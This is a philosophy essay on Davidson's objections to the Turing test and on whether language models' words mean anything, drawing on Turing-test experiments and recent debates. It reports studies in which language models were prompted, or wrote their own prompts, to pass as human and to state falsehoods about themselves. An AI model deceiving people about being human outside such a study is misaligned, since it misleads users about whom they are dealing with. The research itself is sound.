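### From what it thinks to whether it thinks

The third step is doubtful. A passenger who overhears two people chatting in a language she doesn't know is sure they are saying something, though she has no idea what. Davidson could reply that she can see they are people, whereas the interrogator can't see whether he is talking to a person. Still, not knowing which of several things a speaker means is different from having no reason to think he means anything. The interpreter who is unsure whether "gavroo" means hare or rabbit doesn't therefore suspect that it is only a noise.

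Davidson allows the interrogator to infer that thought is responsible for the replies, because they fit the questions so well. She can do this without seeing the machine or its surroundings, but she cannot tell whose thought it is. So her difficulty lies less in working out what the words mean than in deciding whether the machine means something by them or only the programmer did. If she could rule out the programmer as she ruled out the hidden typist, the machine would be the obvious candidate, even if she remained unsure exactly what it meant by some of its words.

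The argument therefore depends heavily on how plausible the programmer is.

### Who supplied the meaning

Davidson's explanation fits the early conversation programs well. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist. As Akoğlan describes it, the program searched the user's sentence for keywords, broke it into pieces, and recombined them with stock phrases according to fixed rules. A program of this kind can turn "I am worried about my mother" into "Why are you worried about your mother?" Weizenbaum knew what a mother is, whereas ELIZA only had a rule for the word. Many users still felt that it understood them, and researchers now call the tendency to read a mind into a simple program the ELIZA effect.

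PARRY, a program the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby introduced in 1972, imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. In 1979 five psychiatrists each interviewed the program and a person. One identified both correctly, another mistook each for the other, a third took both for people, and the remaining two took both for programs. In 1991, at the first Loebner Prize contest for conversation programs, PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. It did so by being whimsical, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its incoherence.

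Language models fit less well, because nobody writes a rule for what to print when someone asks about Turin. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers until the program predicts text well, and the engineers generally cannot tell from those numbers why it gave a particular reply. Turing had expected something like this. He wanted to admit to his test machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because the builders had used largely experimental methods. He also thought that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what went on inside it.

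We can restate Davidson's objection for a language model by putting the people who wrote its training text in the programmer's place. Many of them had been to Turin, and others had read people who had. The model learned patterns from their sentences. On this view, its words make sense to us because those people meant something by similar words, while the model itself means nothing by them.

This is a reasonable account of where the model gets its information, but it does not explain the model's replies as well as Weizenbaum's programming explained ELIZA's. Weizenbaum decided in advance how ELIZA would respond to certain words, whereas no writer decided how a model should respond when a user asks whether it would take the morning or the evening flight to Turin and then objects to its reasons. Something in the machine has to combine the writers' material into an answer that fits the conversation.

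Davidson could say that this is only a more complicated way of connecting words with words, and perhaps it is. But his objection would then depend on the general claim that connections between words are never enough for meaning, and no longer on who set up the connections. That general claim needs a separate argument.

People also learn a great deal from text. A traveller who has never been to Turin and knows it only from a guidebook still refers to Turin when she uses its name. Davidson would point out that she has seen other cities, trains and maps, so her language as a whole is connected to things outside books. The interrogator cannot tell from a typed conversation whether the machine's language has any such connections.

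### What Turing claimed for the game

How far this counts against Turing depends on what he thought a machine would show by doing well in his test. Davidson took him to mean that meaningful replies are sufficient but not necessary for thought. Turing certainly did not treat success as necessary, since he accepted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does.

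In *Davidson on Turing*, the philosopher John-Michael Kuczynski (2005) attributes to Turing the bolder, constitutive claim that a machine that behaves indistinguishably from a thinker is a thinker for that very reason. Kuczynski rejects the evidential reading partly because it seems trivial to him that such behaviour is evidence of thought. But evidence can be strong or weak, and the claim that typed answers are strong evidence, which Davidson denied, is not trivial.

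Others read the game as an operational definition, which defines a term by how it is measured. Akoğlan, who favours this reading, compares it to a company measuring customer satisfaction with a questionnaire without first settling what satisfaction is. She reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland disagreed, arguing in a 2000 article that Turing never proposed any definition. In a 1952 radio broadcast, Turing said he did not want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably only call it a sort of buzzing in his head.

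The 1950 paper seems to support Copeland. Turing says he will replace the question "Can machines think?" and later calls it too meaningless to deserve discussion. He is unlikely to have said this if he thought he had just defined "think".

James Moor offered a more modest reading in *An Analysis of Turing's Test* (1976). He treated success in the game as inductive evidence that a machine thinks, which makes the conclusion probable but could be outweighed by later discoveries. This fits Turing's comparison of his game to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines a machine defending a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests that "a winter's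 day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one.

Good answers in an oral examination are evidence of understanding, though examiners sometimes get it wrong. On Moor's reading, the interrogator should likewise ask how likely a machine that meant nothing by its words would be to answer so well. ELIZA is quite likely to manage it for a few exchanges. Success becomes less likely with each question that nobody could have prepared for, unless the machine is like the one imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which has every sensible reply stored in advance. Davidson showed that a typed conversation leaves room for doubt, but this does not show that it is weak evidence.

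Diane Proudfoot reads Turing's test differently in *Rethinking Turing's Test* (2013). She thinks Turing took intelligence to depend on how observers respond, roughly as being red depends on looking red to normal people in ordinary light. She draws on his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Copeland writes in *The Essential Turing* (2004) that a restricted form of the test first appeared in the report's closing paragraphs.

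If Proudfoot is right, Turing was closer to Davidson than Davidson's criticism suggests. Davidson praised Turing for taking a human interpreter's powers as the only test of thought, so they would disagree mainly about the conditions in which the interpreter should use those powers. Davidson seems to have the better case here, because an interpreter has no good reason to rely on typed conversation alone if she can judge under better conditions.

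Turing may never have settled on one of these views. Whether or not it is exactly what he meant, Moor's is the easiest to defend because it requires no theory of what thinking is.

### What Davidson lost by removing the person

In the Modified Test the interrogator has to say whether the object thinks, which is close to the question Turing wanted to replace. Her standard may be very generous or very strict, and the test would not reveal which. Someone who decides that ELIZA thinks might say the same of almost any program. In Turing's game the interrogator has to tell ELIZA from a human being, so the experimenter can count her mistakes.

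The human competitor also ensures that the interrogator judges person and machine on the same evidence. Davidson says that the interrogator cannot tell what the machine's words are connected with, but this is equally true of the person's words. Normally we can assume that a person learnt her words in the usual way, among the things they refer to, but the interrogator does not know which competitor is the person. So Davidson ought to say that typed conversation alone would not show the interrogator that the person thinks.

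He would probably accept this, and it is not absurd, since we don't usually have to rely on typing alone to find out whether someone thinks. But then his objection is that typing provides too little evidence about anyone, which is no special reason to doubt machines. This is easy to miss when the test no longer includes the woman.

In fairness to Davidson, Turing himself described the oral examination as the imitation game without the second player, so the two tests are more similar than they first appear.

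### The child machine

Davidson thought that a machine needs an appropriate history before it can think, and Turing also discussed giving a machine a history. Turing estimated that he could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the whole program. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a simpler program like a child's mind and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments and partly with instructions in a symbolic language.

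In a footnote, Davidson says that Turing saw educating a machine as an efficient way to produce one with mature thoughts, not the only way. He is right that Turing never required such an education. Turing was not much worried about whether the machine had legs or eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate with each other.

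But "simply" is a little unfair to Turing, who also thought that a machine that had learnt its skills would make mistakes naturally, without special coaching. He used learning to answer Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

At the end of his paper, Turing suggested giving a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teaching it English by pointing things out and naming them. He did not know whether this would work better than starting with something abstract, such as chess, and recommended trying both. The pointing and naming would be very much what Davidson meant by triangulation.

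But the typed game would not show whether any of this had happened, because a machine that learnt the word "dog" from dogs might type the same answers as one that learnt it from sentences about dogs.

### Experiments with language models

Until recently, no program did well in a test of this kind. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report experiments they first released in 2025. Interrogators used a split screen to exchange short messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After at most five minutes, they had to say which was the person. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The participants were 126 students from the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Together they played 1,023 games, with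 a median length of eight messages.

The machines were ELIZA and three language models, GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B. All three models received a prompt, which is a written instruction, telling them to convince the interrogator that they were human and giving some background about the game. For some games with GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, the researchers added a persona, telling the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human:

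| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators could not pick out the human significantly more often than by guessing. Turing instead compared how often interrogators are wrong about the machine with how often they are wrong when telling a man from a woman. Both models passed in both groups when they had the persona. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were not just guessing, and the interrogators usually recognised it as a machine.

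These figures also show that Turing's prediction was modest. A machine fulfils it by winning 30 per cent of five-minute games. Across the two groups, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa reached that rate even without the persona. Among the Prolific participants, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of it.

To test whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran a further experiment with 205 participants and 396 games of fifteen minutes each. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. Even with the extra time, people did not reliably identify GPT-5 or LLaMa as the machine.

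The format of the test may matter more. In an earlier experiment with one witness at a time, interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human in 77 per cent of cases. But when other researchers ran three-party games with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. These experiments used different models, so the format cannot explain the whole gap, but it is probably easier to spot a machine next to a person than on its own. *Who are you?* describes another single-witness game, in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a machine.

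The persona's effect seems to support Davidson, since the researchers appear to have supplied part of the performance. In UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires. Jones and Bergen reply in their paper that every program needs some instructions, and that a language model given none would say that it is one.

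To reduce the researchers' part, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as their human participants and had it write its own prompt, to which they added only an instruction to match the length of the human answers. The game was in Finnish, had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. But of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

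This is some evidence, though not very strong, that a model can now work out for itself how to seem human. With only 36 verdicts, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine. It also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to show that the judges could spot any machine.

Researchers have also tried the game with groups. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held discussions in which each participant was both judge and witness. People still sometimes mistook the models for humans.

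### What an interpreter can learn from these results

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human witnesses. Davidson had considered such a case, and thought Turing would have to count a computer that interrogators consistently preferred to the woman as a winner, although one might also say that it had failed to simulate human thinking. Jones and Bergen explain the result by saying that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like, and that the model fitted their idea of a person better than many people did.

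This helps explain some odd results. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they did not expect an AI to be. Some might have judged Davidson's pebble to be human for a similar reason. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it can answer questions about flights, Italy and Tuesdays that ELIZA could only repeat back to the user. So a machine's win rate is very weak evidence of how much of its output it could explain or defend.

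The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they gave reasons for their verdicts, they most often mentioned the style of the messages. The Finnish judges also paid close attention to language, and those who relied on it were wrong more often than right, because the model wrote convincing colloquial Finnish.

Davidson's interpreter looks for beliefs that are largely true, but in the imitation game, being right can be a disadvantage. Some of Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators picked the human because that person did not know something any AI should know.

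The game also rewards pretence. A language model playing an introverted teenager has been told to say false things about itself, so the interpreter cannot take what it types as a record of its beliefs. People can hide their beliefs too, and lying well requires having many beliefs. But an interpreter who wants to know what a machine believes would do better to question it without asking it to pretend.

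Questions about physical experience might sometimes reveal whether the machine's words are connected with anything. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier experiment with rock climbers, in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. In Jones and Bergen's games, however, questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. People have written a great deal about falling in love and feeling the wind on their faces, and a model can draw on that writing without having experienced either.

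If the machine passed, Davidson could conclude that it produces good English or Finnish, and that its replies suit the conversation and draw on somebody's knowledge. If the conversation were long and honest, he could add that its answers are coherent, as part of the principle of charity requires. He could not conclude that the machine's beliefs are largely true of the world, because that assumes its words are about the same things as ours. Nor could he conclude from a failure that it has no beliefs, since GPT-4o may have lost only because it was too polite.

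To find out whether "the Turin flight" means anything to the machine, the traveller needs to see whether its answer changes when the flight is cancelled. Davidson's remedy was to bring the machine into view so that she could watch it interact with the world.

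## Evidence from watching the machine deal with the world

Davidson first removed the human competitor from Turing's test. He then brought the machine into view, so that the interpreter can see what is happening around it and how its words vary with those events. This change would let the traveller find out whether the machine's answer depends on the flight.

We don't usually need to watch people so closely, because when we see that someone is a person, we assume she learnt her language as people do, among the things it is about. If we don't know her language and have no translator, we have to observe how her words depend on her surroundings and on the people she is talking to. Davidson thought we should not make the usual assumption about a machine, so the interpreter has to make the same observations of it.

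Suppose the machine says "It's raining". In a typed conversation, the interpreter can ask it whether rain is wet and whether people carry umbrellas in it. If she can also see the machine and its surroundings, she can check whether it says this when rain starts to fall and takes it back when the sky clears. Davidson wanted evidence that the machine uses its words to refer to things and knows the conditions under which its sentences are true.

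Davidson adds in a footnote that the machine and the interpreter need only be disposed to hold the same sentences true in the same conditions. They need not talk exactly alike. They may agree that it is raining although only the interpreter mentions it, so she has to ask the machine questions as well as watch it.

One could also bring back the human competitor. Davidson points out that the machine would then have to be visually indistinguishable from a person. Turing saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. Davidson thought Turing might be right about the skin, but that it was "more of a question than he thought".

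### Why two creatures and an object

The new test has the same structure as triangulation, in which two creatures respond to each other and to the same object. If a robot and a woman in a kitchen both react to a cup, the causal chains leading to their responses meet at the cup, as they did at the coffee pot in the earlier example. Davidson took this common cause to be what their words are about.

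The second creature also makes it possible to be wrong. As Akoğlan explains, Davidson thought that having a concept involves understanding that one could apply it to the wrong thing. If a robot alone in the kitchen looks at a flowerpot and says "cup", we could call this a mistake, or we could say its word covers cups and some flowerpots. But if the woman looks at the same object and says "flowerpot", the two of them disagree about an object they can pick up and check.

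Triangulation does not fully settle what the robot's responses are about. The woman and the robot both respond to the cup, but also to its front surface. Their responses also share earlier causes, including the shop the cup came from and the potter who made it. Choosing the nearest common cause rules out the shop and the potter but not the surface. The interpreter ignores the surface because people normally talk about cups, so her choice reflects her own habits.

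The second point of view may also not have to belong to someone else. A robot with two cameras has two causal chains that meet at the cup. If it classifies the object as a cup from one camera and as a flowerpot from the other, it can move closer and look again. Davidson would say that this is not a disagreement, because neither camera believes anything. He may be right, but the robot as a whole would be treating its own first response as open to correction, and it is hard to see why it needs anyone else to do that.

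So there are good grounds to doubt that thought requires a second creature, but the test does not depend on whether it does. The test needs only the evidential claim that an interpreter learns what a machine's words are about by responding to the same things the machine does. She can do that whether or not the machine could have had thoughts on its own.

### Forty scenes with a cup

Suppose a robot faces a table, and the interpreter wants to know what it means by "cup". She prepares 40 scenes in random order. The table holds a white cup, a separate red object such as a ball or a book, both, or neither, with ten scenes of each kind. For each scene, she asks the robot what is there and notes whether it says "cup".

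If it doesn't say "cup", she takes it to be denying that the word applies. She can then count the mistakes she would have to attribute to it on each interpretation:

| On the table | Robot says "cup" | Mistakes if it means "cup" | Mistakes if it means "red thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and red object | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup only | 9 of 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Red object only | 1 of 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
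| All scenes | 20 of 40 | 2 | 18 |

The 20 scenes with both objects or neither do not help her choose between "cup" and "red thing", since the robot is right in all of them on either interpretation. She has to show it one object without the other, just as the interpreter in the earlier example had to find a rabbit to show the speaker who said "gavroo" at hares.

The robot says "cup" in 95 per cent of the scenes with a cup and 5 per cent of those without one. It says "cup" in 55 per cent of the scenes with the red object and 45 per cent of those without it, so the red object's presence makes little difference.

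The correspondence part of charity favours the interpretation with two mistakes over the one with 18. The two mistakes are also easier to explain. If "cup" meant "red thing", the robot would, for no obvious reason, overlook nearly every red object that stood alone and see red in nearly every white cup. If it meant "cup", perhaps the cup the robot missed was lying on its side, and the red object it called a cup was a small round jar.

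More complicated interpretations also do worse than "cup". If the word meant "a cup together with something red", the robot would have made ten mistakes, nine of them in scenes with only a cup. If the word meant "a cup or something red", the robot would also have made ten.

Luck is not a serious explanation. A robot that tossed a coin in each scene would match the presence of the cup at least 38 times in 40 less than once in a billion attempts. But this only shows that the word depends on something that goes with the cup, and several other interpretations survive:

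- **A thing with a handle.** If every cup had a handle, the scenes cannot separate the two. The interpreter should add a jug and a cup without a handle.
- **A certain pattern in the camera.** She could show the robot a photograph of a cup, let it reach for the cup, and see whether it changes its answer.
- **A request.** Perhaps "cup" means "Pass me the cup". What the robot does when she passes it one, or fails to, would help her decide.
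- **The front of a cup, or some other part of one.** Whenever there is a cup on the table, these are there too. Questions about how many there are would help only if she already knew what the robot means by "how many" and "the same". Davidson would probably accept some uncertainty of this kind, as he did with people.

The robot may also mean nothing by the word. A smoke alarm responds reliably to smoke, and an engineer could build a cup alarm that produced the same figures. To rule this out, the interpreter needs to see how "cup" connects with the robot's other words and with what it does. She could ask for coffee and see whether the robot pours it into the cup or over the red book, then break the only cup, ask again, and see whether it looks for a mug. She could also replace the cup with a candle of the same shape and, after the robot has said "cup", show it the wick. A cup alarm would go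 on sounding, but a robot that took back the word and stopped trying to pour would be much easier to interpret as having mistaken the candle for a cup.

She would have to be particularly careful with a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text. It may have learnt from text alone that kitchen tables usually have cups on them. If every picture of a cup showed a kitchen table, it could answer questions about cups well by recognising the table. She should include some bare kitchen tables and put some of the cups in bathtubs. She should also ask the same questions without the pictures. If the model did nearly as well, its answers would be good evidence of what it had learnt from text, but not of any connection between its words and the scenes.

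### What kind of body the machine needs

In the typed test, the only physical fact that mattered was that the machine caused the messages. Davidson thought the open test requires more of the machine's body. The machine must be able to respond to many of the features of the world that the interpreter notices, and she must be able to find out that it is responding to them.

Suppose a robot's only sensor records heat. It might group a cup of fresh coffee with the radiator and fail to notice an empty cup at room temperature. The interpreter would find its use of "cup" erratic until she checked the objects with a thermometer. She might then understand the robot quite well, but they would still have much less to talk about than two people in the same room.

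Davidson does not require the machine to have eyes or a face. Blind people perceive the same objects as sighted people, and there are many ways to express an emotion. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, almost completely paralysed by a stroke, dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. He clearly had thoughts. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that language models think, Cappelen and Dever (2025) also point out that many people who cannot walk or speak aloud still have minds and a language.

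So the machine's body matters mainly because it lets the machine and the interpreter respond to the same things and notice each other doing so. This requires less than Davidson's talk of physical resemblance may suggest.

Because such similarities come in degrees, Davidson thought it most sensible to treat having thoughts as a matter of degree too, as it surely is, he thought, in a developing child. A toddler may call cups, bowls and hats "cup", and later use the word only for cups, ask for the blue one, and complain that somebody has hidden it. She need not have begun to have beliefs about cups on any particular day. Likewise, a robot might be easy to interpret when it deals with cups but impossible to interpret when it talks about days of the week.

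But Davidson moves rather quickly from limits on communication to limits on thought. The interpreter may find few beliefs in the heat-sensing robot because it has few, or because she can't detect the ones it has. Davidson could treat these two possibilities as the same only because he assumed that whatever we could not interpret is not thought, and Ellis gave good reasons to question that premise. The child is a better example of degrees of thought, since her grasp of how cups relate to other things develops, and not only her parents' ability to understand her. Holism can explain such degrees without any premise about interpreters.

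### Machines that learn only from text

A machine that learns only from text and communicates only in text seems to have no dealings with the world that the interpreter could watch. Akoğlan applies triangulation to such language models and thinks they lack the experience of the outside world that using a language requires. Even if one of them passed Turing's test to everyone's satisfaction, we still could not tell whether it thinks, because we would not share a world with it in which we could observe it.

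Her conclusion is about what we can know, and she does not claim that these models cannot think. She suggests that a robot that can sense and move might meet Davidson's demand, or perhaps a model that combines language with vision and other abilities. But she also wants to be able to observe how a machine reasons and produces language. Davidson did not ask for this. He thought that knowing a machine's program would not necessarily reveal what it thinks, or even whether it thinks.

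Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw a much stronger conclusion. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions.
2. Language models cannot have those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes it is the animal, but it is a baseball bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the baseball bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention determines which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners understood her differently.

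They extend this to all words, since people could in principle use any string of letters to mean anything, and something has to connect a speaker to one language rather than another. The intention need not be conscious, as long as Sita's thought about the animal explains why she said "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case for the second premise on how language models work. A model breaks text into short pieces, which are often not words, and represents each piece as a list of numbers. They say that "bat" gets the same list whether it means the animal or the baseball bat, so nothing inside the model could settle which it means. But the list is the same only at the start. A transformer, the usual design, then repeatedly adjusts it based on the surrounding words, so "bat" ends up with different numbers in a sentence about caves and in one about baseball. This removes one of their reasons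 for thinking that the model couldn't intend to talk about an animal, though it doesn't show that the model does intend to.

They have a better argument, which involves English*, a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If a community wrote text in English* with exactly the same statistical patterns as our English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same internal numbers as a model trained on English, and the two would give the same replies. So the numbers alone cannot determine what either model means.

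Davidson could accept this without concluding that the models mean nothing. He was an externalist: he thought the content of a thought depends partly on its causal connections with things outside the thinker, so two machines could be exactly alike inside and mean different things. But the example does support his complaint about typed conversation, because an interrogator who saw only the replies could not tell English from English*. She could tell by watching the robot in the kitchen. If "cup" means "red thing" in English*, a robot that had learnt to use the word as English* speakers do would say it in different scenes from a robot that had learnt English.

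This also limits the scope of their conclusion. On their account, an unconscious belief requires internal states that vary systematically with what the belief is about. A robot that can tell cups from jugs and candles may well have such states, even if a language model controls it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a language model's output to a trail left by an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand. A passer-by can read the trail as English, but only by pretending that somebody wrote it. They call this ersatz meaning, and they think it is often useful, because treating a model's output as English can give us true beliefs. But if the sentence contained the word "bat" and the passer-by asked the ant which kind it meant, she would get no answer, whereas a language model can usually explain that it meant the animal and stick to that meaning for the rest of the conversation. The more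 reliably we can predict what a model will write next by treating its output as meaningful, the less this looks like pretence.

### Whether being told things is contact with the world

Cappelen and Dever argue in the opposite direction, starting from what they take to be a plain observation, that ChatGPT can tell us that Paris is in France. If a theory of meaning requires a certain connection to the world for this, they conclude that ChatGPT has that connection. They think we should be more confident of the observation than of any theory about what meaning requires.

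This would not have persuaded Davidson, who denied that a sentence on a screen is enough to show that the machine has told us something. But Cappelen and Dever are right that philosophers have no well-established theory of meaning that excludes language models.

They also explain how the model could be causally connected with Paris. It is connected through the words of the people who wrote its training text, much as we are connected with Aristotle through a long series of other people's words. Our contact with cups depends on our eyes and nerves, and they see no reason why contact through text should not count.

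Cappelen and Dever quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who objected that nothing can have beliefs about our world unless it can revise them appropriately in response to evidence from it. They reply with a conversation about a bag of 1,000 marbles, of which 999 are red and large and one is blue and small. The user picks one at random, and ChatGPT is 99.9 per cent confident that it is red. When the user says that the marble is small, ChatGPT lowers its confidence that it is red to zero, although it then calls blue only "highly likely". Cappelen and Dever count being told something as a way of encountering a fact, so they conclude that ChatGPT revises its beliefs when it gets new evidence.

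The example shows that the model's answers fit together, but the model would have written exactly the same things if the user had made up the bag of marbles or lied about the size of the one he picked. The same is true of a person at the other end of a telephone, so this is not a good reason to deny that the model has beliefs. But it does give an interpreter good reason not to rely on such conversations to learn what the model means by "small" and "blue".

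Cappelen and Dever's causal explanation also has trouble with names that many people share. In an earlier book, they proposed that a system can refer to the main causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of the model's information about the name, the name would refer to the boxer even when the model reported another Muhammad's credit score to him. An obvious repair is to give the customer's own file, which the model has just processed, more weight here than its training. What a model's words refer to would then depend partly on what it is dealing with at the time.

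### New names for new things

A model can also give something a name that nobody has used for it before. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), first defend the idea that models resemble photocopiers. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the copier has no beliefs, because its words inherit their meaning from the author's. They argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning this way, if the model copies the individual words from its training text and its ability to combine them intelligibly depends on that text being intelligible.

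This explanation fails if a name refers to something that the training text never used it for. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and state true facts about them without revealing who they were. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

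Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the people around the model could have given the new name its reference. The people who rated the model's answers in training might have done so, but models without this training can also produce apparently meaningful text. The user may have intended the name to refer to someone, but Lederman and Mahowald think it would still refer if a random process had generated the same request. The reader can interpret the name, but that is not enough to make it refer. If frogs evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and gave it only on nights before rain, we could learn about the weather from it, but the frogs would not be speaking English. If the model itself intended the name to refer to Robespierre, that would explain the reference. They conclude that such cases provide some evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

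The evidence from Marion Starlight is fairly weak. Most of the description also fits Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day. The answer doesn't show that the model had settled on one of them before it began to write. An interpreter could ask further questions, such as where Starlight was born, and see whether the answers all fit the same man, but she and the model can't observe Robespierre together to check the answers against him.

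Lederman and Mahowald's other example avoids this problem because the things the model names are on the screen, where the user can see them too. The model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names. Lederman and Mahowald did not report a trial of this task, but they judged it well within the abilities of language models.

### Talking about a shared file

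A conversation about such a picture seems to satisfy the conditions for triangulation, because the interpreter and the model both respond to the picture and to each other. Suppose the model has drawn a house and called the chimney "Dorp". The interpreter can delete the chimney and ask whether Dorp is still there. She can also move the chimney, add a second one, or change the door instead, and see which changes affect the model's use of the name. This is the cup experiment with text characters instead of cups.

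The model receives the picture as a sequence of characters, so it does not see it as she does and may not detect that two characters are in the same column. The robot did not see the cup as she did either. The number of features of the picture that she and the model can both respond to is what matters.

A more serious difficulty is that the picture and the interpreter's remarks reach the model in the same form, so it may be responding only to what she says about the picture. She can test this by falsely telling it that she has deleted the chimney. If it agrees that the chimney is gone, it is probably following her words. If it points out that the chimney is still there, it is treating the picture as something she can be wrong about, which is much of what Davidson wanted from triangulation.

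A machine that deals only with text may still share a small world with its interpreter. The objects in that world are lines, numbers and characters, and the interpreter can learn what the machine's words for them mean. But she does not learn from this that its word "Turin" refers to a city, because the machine could discuss a timetable just as well if she replaced "Turin" with "Blick" throughout.

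She would learn more from a file that changes with the world. Suppose the machine can read the airline's live record of flights. When the airline cancels the Turin flight, the record changes, and so does the machine's answer. But "the Turin flight" could refer to the flight or to a line in the record, just as "cup" could mean "cup" or "red thing" as long as the two always appeared together. She has to look at cases where the record doesn't match the flight, such as a morning when the airline has cancelled the flight and nobody has updated the record.

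A machine with no other source of information will get this wrong, as a travel agent in a windowless office would, though the agent could telephone the airport. Cappelen and Dever deny that having several kinds of evidence is especially important, since someone who doubts one piece of testimony can always ask for another. They may be right about what it takes to have beliefs, but the interpreter learns more from a machine with several sources, because the sources can conflict. If the record still shows the traveller's flight as on time, but fifty passengers write to say that they are stranded and the machine tells her the flight is cancelled, she has good evidence that it is talking about the flight.

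## Evidence from a machine's history, and Kuczynski's objection

Suppose the traveller watches a machine for a month, and as far as she can tell it uses every word as she does. It says "dog" when it sees a dog, takes the word back when the animal turns out to be a fox, and talks sensibly about leads and vets. Davidson thought she might still not know what the machine means, or whether it means anything. In his view, that also depends on how the machine came to use its words this way.

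She could assume that a person had learnt the word from dogs. But Davidson points out that an engineer may have given the machine a camera and a program that makes it say "That's a dog" whenever someone asks and a dog is in range. The machine's history presumably involved some knowledge of dogs, but it was the engineer who had that knowledge.

### Dogs and cogs

To show why the past matters, Davidson uses an argument he credits to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. In it, a man has never seen or heard of a dog. He has spent his life among animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. Davidson calls them cogs, though the man calls them "dogs". One day he meets a real dog and says "That's a dog". Anyone listening would think he was right, but Davidson says he has made a mistake, because his word applies to cogs.

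An interpreter who watched the man only with dogs would never discover this, because he responds to them just as she does. She would have to find out where he had been before.

The example is more convincing for words like "dog" than for words like "table". Many people think that an animal is a dog because of its ancestry or biology, so something could look exactly like a dog without being one. But an object that looks exactly like a table and is used as one is a table, so a man who has spent his life among such objects has spent it among tables.

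The man in the example also means something by "dog", namely cogs. So the example shows that a different past can give a word a different meaning, but not that a word without a past has no meaning. Davidson says that if the computer has never experienced a dog, it can't mean dog by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything at all. The example supports the first claim, but the second needs a further premise, that the computer has experienced nothing else its word could be about.

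Davidson admitted he couldn't say exactly what kind of history thought requires, but he thought some cases were clear. Someone born long after the American Civil War can't remember it, however much she has heard about it. You don't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with. And you don't understand a language unless your use of its words is connected in many places with experiences like these. He counts correspondence, even though two people who have only exchanged letters have only ever had each other's words.

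### Swampman

Davidson's most famous example, from 1987, is a creature with no past. He imagines standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write articles on radical interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference. Yet Davidson says that Swampman can't recognise these friends, since he has never met them, that he doesn't mean house by "house", and that he has no thoughts at all.

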